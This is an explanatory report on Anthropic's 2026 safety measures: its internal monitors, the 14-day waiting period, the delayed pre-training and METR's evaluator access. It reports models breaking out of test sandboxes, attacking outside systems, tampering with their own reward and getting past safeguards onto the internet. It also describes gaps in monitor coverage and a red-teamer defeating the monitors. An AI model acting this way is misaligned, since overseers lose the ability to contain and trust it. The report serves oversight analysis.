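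Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments to find out how they would affect it. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several public models went nearly as far. Comparing the same model before and after this training gives good evidence that reward hacking in training can produce this sort of recklessness.

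It is weaker evidence about the summer. The experimental model was trained on a high concentration of bad environments, and in September Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared during RL but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Anthropic found that adding more environments aimed at alignment reduced it.

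### The layers around internal use

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the safety measures around the company's own use of its models into two groups: monitors, which review activity after the fact, and blocking measures, which stop an action before it takes effect. The difference matters most when harm is irreversible. If an agent makes a bad change to code, staff can find and undo it the next day, but they can't undo the theft of a model.

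Automated monitors review records of what agents have done and flag anything suspicious. Their weak point was coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report from a security perspective, highlights a 0.2% sampling rate for evaluations and an unmonitored agent that deleted jobs. If the sampling was random, the chance of reviewing any of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents was about 1.4%, so even a perfect monitor would almost certainly have missed them. By August 31, Anthropic had extended this review to most other forms of internal agent use, which implies that it had not covered them before and still didn't cover all of them.

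**Blocking.** For the most autonomous kinds of internal use, Anthropic relies on isolation or on classifiers that can stop an action before it happens. It later tested several systems on the three main incidents:

| System | Result on the three main incidents |
| --- | --- |
| New live blocking monitors | Caught the behavior reliably |
| Cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model | Would have blocked all three |
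| Classifiers for autonomous work in Claude Code and similar products | Would have blocked two |
| New after-the-fact monitors that read the chain of thought | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The missed case worried Anthropic most. The company says a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor too, and that it is working on the problem. The good results are somewhat weaker evidence because Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the tests.

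**Isolated environments.** Anthropic normally trains and evaluates its models in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from the rest of the company. Since developing Mythos Preview, it has used its own models to look for weaknesses in these sandboxes. In the spring, it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These measures did not help in the July incidents, which took place in another firm's environment with the internet connection left open.

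**Review of code changes.** Automated reviewers check changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so this review matters a great deal. AI also does at least part of the reviewing, and a reviewer similar to Claude may miss some of the same errors.

**Protection of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. In the spring Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold them, though it did not say by how much. This was part of a wider effort that began in April, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The security work Amodei announced on November 30 therefore followed similar work done before the listing.

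**Review before internal deployment.** This layer checks a new model before Anthropic's own staff and systems start to use it. The check has to come this early because staff usually have a model before customers do, and some models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse of it but doesn't limit what the model might do inside the company.

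Axios also reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers its layers "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is of a kind it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" if a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows. For the second case, the company relies mainly on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist.

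In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that one of its researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and had defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would probably detect a model working out its plan. This test is more informative than a review of documents, such as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but not whether the monitors work as Anthropic says.

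From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This failure had nothing to do with misaligned models, but as in the July incidents, nobody had connected a working safeguard to one part of the company's activity, and it took months for anyone to notice. Anthropic didn't have to tell the public about much of this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found some of the disclosures alarming but wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to reveal them all. Other developers may look safer only because they have published less.

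### The roadmap in October

Most of the goals in Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap have target dates. The company can change a goal, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. The last update before the listing was on October 19, a week before Anthropic published its prospectus.

| Goal | State on October 19, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Find jailbreaks in-house as well as the bug bounty does | Complete, ahead of a January 2027 target |
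| Prototypes for extreme security and for checking which model produced an output | "Broadly achieved", after a move of the deadline from May to September |
| Better security across the company | Open until July 2027, now with data centers and platform security added |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, with AI to search them | Open until January 2027 |
| Automatic investigation of attacks by users | Open until January 2027 |
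| Checks that models follow Claude's Constitution, the document on how Claude should behave | Retired in its current form |

The evidence for the jailbreak goal is strong but narrow. Anthropic compared its automated system with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of filters, 24 comparisons in all. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. All of the comparisons involved filters against biological weapons. They show that Anthropic has become better at finding holes in the filters that limit what outsiders can get from Claude, but they have little bearing on whether the company can contain Claude itself.

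The two security prototypes are less complete than they appear in the table. One is a trial version of Anthropic's main systems under extreme security. Anthropic built it mostly to learn how much the security would slow people down, and did not focus on the physical protection such a setup would need. The other prototype checks that an output came from a particular set of model weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all the text its models produce internally, which has already caught one rare and harmless fault.

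Anthropic retired the Constitution goal partly because a routine check of its training data had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. This result doesn't show that the data was clean, because those reviews had let flawed environments through. The company also acknowledged testing its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

"Eyes on everything" is the goal most relevant to AI that helps build its successors. In the roadmap, Anthropic wrote that its systems might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then, including this one. The determination that Anthropic had met its threshold for accelerated research came on November 10, about seven weeks before the monitoring was due. It was based partly on models that had not yet arrived, so Anthropic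 had some time to finish the monitoring before they did, though it had not said how much.

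## How does the 14-day waiting period work, and how much does it slow progress?

Anthropic's researchers must wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it to make later models more capable. They can keep using older models for that research in the meantime, so each wait delays progress by less than 14 days, and at present probably by less than seven. Forecasters who modeled the rule expect it to delay the main milestones by two to five weeks in total, if it stays in force throughout a period of rapid self-improvement.

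### What the rule covers

The waiting-period rule, a single sentence quoted by Häggström, applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step towards a speed limit to prevent full RSI".

Two of the waiting period's terms are fairly clear. It applies only to the new model, so older models may stay in use. The new model can be used for safety and security work from the first day, according to Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter. The other terms are open to interpretation, and on some readings the rule would have very little effect.

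It isn't obvious when training ends, because a laboratory trains a model in stages, with pre-training first and then reinforcement learning and other refinements. Along the way it saves checkpoints, which are working copies of the model at that point. If the 14 days start after the last stage, the rule's wording doesn't cover an earlier checkpoint, even one that is already better at research than any finished model. About three weeks before Amodei's essay, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to decide when training is over. The developer would file each checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed.

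"The frontier" could also mean either the industry's frontier or Anthropic's own. Under the first reading, a Claude model that only caught up with a competitor's best would be exempt, even if it was much better than anything Anthropic's researchers already had. Under the second, someone still has to decide how large an advance counts. Amodei's proposal for a law refers to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which is vague but at least rules out trivial updates. The annawang proposal is stricter, covering a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and penalizing a developer that wrongly treats a family as exempt.

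The condition about purpose is probably the hardest to apply. An engineer might ask the new model to speed up a data pipeline for current customers or for the next training run, and the code could be the same either way. Amodei counts code for filtering training data among the mundane uses of AI, but the wording of the rule is unclear about whether such work is research. Because Claude writes most of the company's code, the answer could determine whether the rule covers a large or small part of the model's internal use.

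The exemption for safety work has a similar problem, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in its proposal that companies spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety. Auditors would check that companies publish the code and results of that work, with limited exceptions, so that nobody has to rule on what counts as safety. Anthropic's exemption does not include a test like this.

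The rule also doesn't name anyone to check compliance. Lifland and colleagues write that auditors would need to tell which interactions involve an AI automating AI research. Anthropic's own managers would need to do the same to enforce the wait, and the central records of AI development that would help them are not due until January.

Finally, the waiting period ends after 14 days regardless of the test results. If testers found something worrying on day 13, the rule alone would still let researchers start using the model two days later. Any longer delay would have to come from Anthropic's other safety measures, such as its review before internal deployment.

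It may be some time before anyone can see how Anthropic interprets the rule. The company doesn't plan to begin pre-training its next model before January, so the rule may not apply until well into 2027, unless Anthropic applies it to a further version of an existing model.

### What one wait costs

A simplified example gives a sense of the cost. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of Anthropic's actual speed.

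Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, and the laboratory keeps using the old one during a wait of *d* days. With the new model, it would have finished the research it did during the wait in *d*/*s* days. The wait therefore delays research by *d* − *d*/*s* days, or *d*(1 − 1/*s*).

| Length of the wait | Days lost if *s* = 1.2 | Days lost if *s* = 2 | Days lost if *s* = 10 |
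| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2.3 | 7 | 12.6 |
| 60 days | 10 | 30 | 54 |
| 90 days | 15 | 45 | 81 |

The waiting period always sets progress back by less than 14 days, because the old model keeps working in the meantime. The setback is also small when the new model is only slightly better, which is when waiting matters least.

METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did in a period that ended in October 2025. Anthropic has trained several models since then, so the step from one model to the next is probably smaller than a doubling. That would put *s* below 2, so seven days is likely somewhat high for now.

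The rule could slow progress even less, because Anthropic would have spent some of the 14 days anyway on the checks it already runs before its staff use a new model. If those checks take five days, the rule adds only nine days of waiting, slowing progress by four and a half days at *s* = 2.

### What happens as models come closer together

Successive models can come closer together in ability or in time, and the two have different effects on the delay.

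Suppose research eventually runs at eight times its present pace. If three models each double the speed, each 14-day wait delays research by 7 days, for a total of 21 days. If it takes six models with smaller speedups, each wait delays research by about 4 days, for a total of about 25. With twelve models, the delay is about 2 days each and about 27 in total. As the speedups get smaller, the total approaches 14 times the natural logarithm of 8, or about 29 days.

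Dividing the same progress into smaller steps therefore doesn't weaken the rule, as long as every step triggers a wait. In the twelve-model case, though, each model speeds up research by only 19%, so a company could plausibly say that none of them advances the frontier. It would then reach the same point with no delay.

How much the wait slows progress also depends on how often new models arrive. Losing seven days lengthens the interval between models by about 4% if they arrive every six months, and by 23% if they arrive every 30 days. If they arrive less than 14 days apart, a newer model is always out before the previous one finishes its wait, so researchers never do this work with the newest one.

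The rule also limits how fast the loop can run, because a model can't help to build a successor until 14 days after its own training. A chain in which each model helps to build the next can therefore add at most 26 models a year. A 90-day wait would allow four. The 14-day wait has little effect while new generations are months apart, but it would matter a great deal if AI could produce a better model every few days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison to the rods that hold back a nuclear reactor's chain reaction is reasonable for a fast loop, but less so at today's speed.

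### What the forecasts add

The formula describes one wait at a time. To estimate the combined effect of several waits, forecasters have to assume how many models will follow and how much each will speed up research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a model of "takeoff", the period when AI research rapidly accelerates itself. Lifland, who works there, used the group's modeling to estimate the delays to an AI that can fully automate AI research and to an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

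| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows with each milestone because more models have had to wait by then, but it isn't proportional to the length of the wait. A 60-day wait is more than four times as long as a 14-day one but delays superintelligence only about 3.4 times as much. Gould and Bostock's explanation for the small totals matches the formula: research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

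The simple formula provides a check on these results. If progress comes in many small steps, a 14-day wait causes a total delay of 37 days when research ends up about 14 times as fast as at the start. A 60-day wait causes a total delay of 126 days when research ends up about eight times as fast. The two speeds would match if the formula captured everything in the forecasting model, but they are close enough to suggest that the forecasts don't depend on anything unusual.

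The estimates come from the same group's modeling, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He calls the assumptions for the longer wait generous because they require the law to be in force in January 2027 and to apply to every incremental improvement. If Anthropic or a regulator exempted small updates, the delays would be shorter.

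### Why 14 days for Anthropic and 60 to 90 for everyone

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amodei defends the short wait by saying that Anthropic may lengthen it over time and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. The second point is true, but it would also apply to a one-day wait.

He recommends the longer period as a general rule because self-improvement comes in degrees and a law needs a principled cutoff. A fixed wait sets that cutoff by time, so regulators don't have to approve or forbid particular uses one at a time. The 60 to 90 days would be a starting point that a qualified agency could increase substantially. A wait of any length is still not a ban, because once it ends, the company can, under the rule, let a model do as much of the work on its successor as it likes.

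Competition is the most obvious reason for the gap between the two figures. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". He wrote this about the six-week training delay, but it applies more strongly to a wait of up to three months for every new model. Reuters attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' wish for new models. This is Reuters' interpretation. Amodei did not give that reason, but he would have been unlikely to do so in the month of the company's listing.

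The 14 days are easier to justify as a testing period. Every run in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents ended within a day and a half, so two weeks is long enough to repeat that kind of test many times before a model works on its successor. The annawang proposal starts at 10 days and possibly rises to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear, for example when many copies work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks.

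The exemption for safety work also makes the wait a little more useful than its length suggests. For two weeks, the people working on monitoring and alignment can use the company's best model while those working on capabilities can't. How much the safety staff can do with it depends on whether they have enough computing power and well-defined problems, and on how strictly Anthropic separates the two kinds of work.

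### The objection that it is far too short

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, was almost speechless at the 14-day figure. He supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, less than three months.

Häggström makes two assumptions in Anthropic's favor: that no progress happens during a wait, and that the wait creates no overhang, a stock of unused ideas that would speed up progress afterward. If the old model instead keeps doing research during the waits, six waits delay progress by 42 days when each new model doubles the speed of research, or by 14 days when each speeds it up by a fifth. The full 84 days is therefore the most that six waits could delay progress. More generations would raise that maximum,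 but Häggström thinks six may already be far too many.

Lifland is less dismissive, calling the effect of the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and seeing some value in practicing the technique. He wants a longer wait because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Even if every company waited 60 to 90 days, that would delay progress by only months. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and also delay the point when models could sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals.

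Amodei would accept part of this criticism, since he calls the wait small himself. He never promised a halt, and in September he wrote that progress "will still seem fast" after the slowdown he wanted. He also considers the wait one measure among several, and he thinks developers can make the risks very small through careful choices. Lifland disagrees that careful choices can do this, and calculations about waiting periods can't settle that disagreement.

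The critics are right, though, that the effect is small by Amodei's own standard. Gould and Bostock quote his September argument that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate a delay of about five weeks from the rule he has adopted and about four months from the one he recommends. If each day of waiting continued to add about two days of delay, a full year of delay would require a wait of nearly six months. An agency could eventually require that under his proposal, but he starts with 60 to 90 days.

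Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds. He reads Amodei as unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome, and that Anthropic could also abandon the project altogether. Amodei rejects the general idea of stopping as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would mean giving up great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

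Häggström and Amodei reject each other's assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is and what competitors would do, so calculating the length of the delay can't settle their disagreement. If Häggström is right about the danger, 84 days is far too short, but so is a year. If Amodei is right that others would carry on, stopping Anthropic might not delay the dangerous models by much either.

### The objection that a company shouldn't slow down alone

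Conversely, a skeptic could say that even a 14-day wait is a mistake, because a company that waits while its competitors don't will lose ground and may end up with less influence over how anyone builds AI. The timing of recent events lends this argument some support. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in October, but credited self-improvement for the gains in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's essay.

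Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and onto the internet. That delay was a response to an incident rather than a standing rule like Anthropic's, but it shows that a competitor will sometimes accept a delay.

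Amodei answers the objection with what he calls the Race to the Top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. Other companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that isn't in the lead still influences others, though less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to race for first, especially if the standard it sets is still woefully inadequate, as he thinks it is.

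A similar argument applies between countries. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A four-month delay from a legal wait would use up a third or more of that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. Lifland and colleagues doubt that they would, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei as answering that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

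As a rough illustration, if Anthropic leads its nearest competitor by three months and each new model doubles the speed of research, its own 14-day wait would use up about 8% of the lead per model. The company could sustain that for several generations. A 90-day wait would use up half the lead, and a second would use up the rest. This supports Amodei's preference for making the longer wait a rule for everyone.

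On the same assumptions, a 30-day wait would delay progress by 15 days per model, or about a sixth of the lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a new model rarely doubles the speed of research on its own. These assumptions therefore do not show that 14 days is the longest wait Anthropic could accept.

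## What did delaying the next model and holding back releases involve?

The waiting period will matter only when Anthropic next finishes training a frontier model. But by the time Amodei published his essay on November 30, Anthropic had already postponed pre-training its next model, restricted internal use of one frontier model, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. The postponement drew most of the headlines, but by one estimate it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

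### What stopped and what carried on

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Length | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postponing pre-training | The next model's first training run, due in November | Smaller research and development projects | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic being satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Limiting internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff and systems | Limited use, and testing | Unknown | More testing and stronger monitoring |
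| Pausing general release | Public launches of new frontier models | Sales of existing models, and use inside the company | Unknown | Better misuse classifiers |

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier Claude model until January to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pre-training produces the weights, so the protection against theft has to be in place first. It is also cheaper to correct a flaw in the training method before paying for the run. In a footnote, Amodei says that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

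**Internal deployment.** Anthropic restricted internal use of the model but did not ban it. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei calls it only "a frontier model" and uses the past tense throughout, so staff may already be using it freely. Anthropic was reviewing new models before internal use well before November, and the review seems to have made a difference in this case.

Amodei said Anthropic was holding back general release because it had found that its misuse classifiers were below the standard it thinks more capable models need. Better classifiers would stop more users from misusing a model and might block some of the model's own misbehavior, but they wouldn't make it any better aligned. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause more broadly, as a way to ensure that safety and security keep up with development.

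It isn't clear when the release pause began. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Rojas found that they were still the newest models on its news page on December 1. If the pause began after those launches, it started between November 9 and November 30, so it could have come before or after the listing. It could also have begun earlier, in which case the 5.2 models may have been among the launches that Anthropic pushed back. The pause also may not have covered limited offerings, like that of Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic might not count them as "general" releases.

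Anthropic had held back models before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei had already cited a four-month hold on Mythos when he defended the company's safety record in October.

### Why the stage matters

When Anthropic holds a model back only from the public, its own researchers can still use it. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) gives an idea of what such a model can do. Over several months, the company used an unreleased research model to find critical flaws in widely used software. The report describes five attacks that the model built by linking flaws together, including one that let an attacker run code through the Chrome browser after a single click by the victim and another that did the same in Linux without any click. A model that can do this security research could probably also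 do useful work on its successor.

A pause in releases can widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can see, because customers keep the old model while the new one speeds up research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace rose when METR included internal models, so judging progress by the public models during a pause is likely to underestimate it.

Limiting internal deployment directly slows that research for as long as the limit lasts. It may also slow some safety work, because Anthropic uses its best models to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

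Postponing pre-training takes effect earlier than either of these. Until the run happens, there is no new model to steal, misuse or use for research. If nothing else changes, it also delays every later step, including further training, internal use, the 14-day wait and release.

### What six weeks is worth

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic makes up none of the lost time, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead.

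Lifland reaches a very different result with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. He estimates that the 42-day training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, about 5 to 7% of its length, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He also thinks the training delay slows capabilities less than a 14-day waiting period would if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff.

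The continuing research probably explains most of the difference. If Anthropic's researchers found better training methods during the six weeks, the January run could use them from the start, and the resulting model would arrive later but be somewhat more capable than one from the November run. Researchers can also keep improving existing models in the meantime.

Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Amodei is talking about lost time on the next model, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive, which could be several models later. The next model could come out a month late without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

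The postponement therefore does little to slow capabilities. It may be more useful for giving the security staff at least six more weeks to prepare before they have new weights to protect, a benefit that Lifland's estimate doesn't measure.

### Staff and security fixes

Anthropic took the staff for this work from the teams that advance its models' capabilities. Rojas reports that the dozens of people it had already moved came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models), and that they are staying in alignment and security indefinitely. The more than 100 others come from the same three teams. Moving them should slow capabilities work as well as help with safety, though it's hard to tell how much without knowing the size of those teams. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the training delay made it easier to move people.

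*AI thinks different* (Birchler, 2026) quotes Amodei on the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic found and fixed in its internal systems. Amodei expects readers to think that this is a lot, or that the company used to be unusually insecure. He answers that the number is "representative" of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. In that passage he doesn't break the issues down by severity, or say what counts as one issue or when the search began. Reuters links the fixes to the training delay, but fixing them all in November would have meant about 600 a day, so the work probably started earlier.

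Birchler, a designer who writes about technology, finds the number believable. He says he has seen much higher counts from companies that scanned their software with Mythos, and that many companies with access to the model had already been through security audits and bug bounties. He doesn't name the companies with higher counts, so his account only weakly supports Amodei's claim.

Anthropic also tracks flaws that its models find in other people's software, and a company could honestly report totals that differ by a factor of about 60, depending on what it counts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws on November 2. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, about 94% of those checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security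 Issues* (2026) reports 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with confirmed patches for 629.

Anthropic can fix its internal systems more easily because it doesn't have to wait for outside developers. But Amodei gives only the number of issues the company found and fixed. He doesn't say how many known issues are still open or whether the fixed ones were serious.

It also doesn't show how many flaws remain undiscovered. Two independent searches would allow a rough estimate. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second search found 40% of the flaws on the first list, so its 80 flaws are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 200. Together the searches found 140, leaving about 60 undiscovered. If similar AI models did both searches, they would tend to miss the same flaws, and the estimate would be too low.

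An attacker needs only one way in, and can sometimes create one by combining several small flaws, as Anthropic's research model did. Fixing thousands of flaws in minor systems could therefore matter less than fixing one in the system that stores the weights.

### Was there an incident behind the delay?

Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred", had caused the delay. His denial was only about the cause of the delay. The summer's incidents had already led Anthropic to change its testing and training, and in October outsiders got into its own business systems.

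Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the company's bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

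Both sides agree that Cathedral got in but disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says the weights were not exposed, which matters most for the training delay because protecting them was one of the main reasons for it. The intrusion still shows a limit of the 18,000 fixes, since Anthropic can repair every flaw it finds in its own code and remain open to attack through software another company wrote.

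Amodei's denial also covers only past incidents. It doesn't address what a future model might do, which worried some of his staff. On November 24, six days before the essay, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios wrote that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

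Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a good argument against relying on a release pause alone. Anthropic also said that it may slow down or hold back, which anticipated the essay. It had most likely decided on the postponement before the Axios article appeared, so the article probably didn't prompt it. The employees' doubts could have contributed, since they must have existed before Axios reported them. But "many" is vague, and the article doesn't establish how common these doubts were or whether they influenced the decision.

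Two days after the essay, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances that aren't obvious. He was discussing the company's record in general, but the same uncertainty applies here. Anthropic might have made the same announcement if the next model's security had not been ready in November.

### What happens in January

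Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Rojas, Reuters and Ortutay all report this condition, but none reports a more specific requirement, such as a test that the company's security must pass before the run begins. Anthropic therefore appears not to have published criteria for resuming. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the condition has been met, since it depends on the company's own judgment.

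Amodei's proposed law is more demanding on this point. Ortutay quotes him as favoring a block on training or deploying models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Someone would have to write down both the thresholds and the improvements to apply such a rule.

Anthropic could begin by making the roadmap goals due in January, such as the central records of AI development, conditions for starting the run. That would give outsiders something definite to check. Anthropic doesn't appear to have made any of these goals a condition.

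As of December 3, Rojas reported no date for starting pre-training or launching the next model. Anthropic had not withdrawn any of its current models. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, at $106.45, although a single day's rise can have many causes.

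## What can outside evaluators see and publish?

Anthropic hasn't published the conditions for starting its next training run in January, but six outside evaluators from the nonprofit METR may be able to judge whether the company is ready. Since October, they have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove evidence from them, and in November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

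### What METR can reach

Anthropic announced the arrangement on October 15, eleven days before it made its prospectus public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as the first step in keeping Amodei's September promise of "employee-like" access for an outside team.

According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six people from METR, an outside evaluator, can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. They also have company hardware and workspace in Anthropic's offices. METR can also talk to employees, and interviewed some for its study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating.

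Employee-like access still has limits. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models in the acceleration study. That study began in August, so METR may have more access now.

Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Even if that worked perfectly, METR would know only what Anthropic knows. An evaluator reading the same records as the risk team would probably have missed the summer's break-ins too. To find them, METR would have had to ask why some tests had no monitor.

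METR took no payment for the acceleration study. It relies on outside funding, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does depend on AI companies for access to models and free tokens (the units of text companies use to measure model use). Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of Anthropic's tokens for data analysis, so METR was probably using Claude to help study Anthropic.

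Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have published how long the arrangement lasts or how either can end it. Amodei promised "ongoing" access, but Anthropic gave it voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it. The main deterrent is that a public break with METR would be hard to explain after that promise.

### What METR can publish

METR reaches its own conclusions and can publish them without Anthropic's approval (also reported in Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions, which it describes as narrow.

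The right to redact looks wider in METR's account of its acceleration study. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", but that METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

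"Narrow" may refer to the type of information removed rather than the amount. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That rule would leave a report on most subjects largely intact, but it can remove most of the best evidence from a study of how Anthropic speeds up its research, because nearly all of that evidence could help a competitor do the same.

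METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, fits this explanation. The companies redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. If the subject made the difference, the public will see the least evidence about recursive self-improvement, the risk that Amodei's new measures are meant to slow.

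Anthropic has a reason to be careful about what it shares with outside evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

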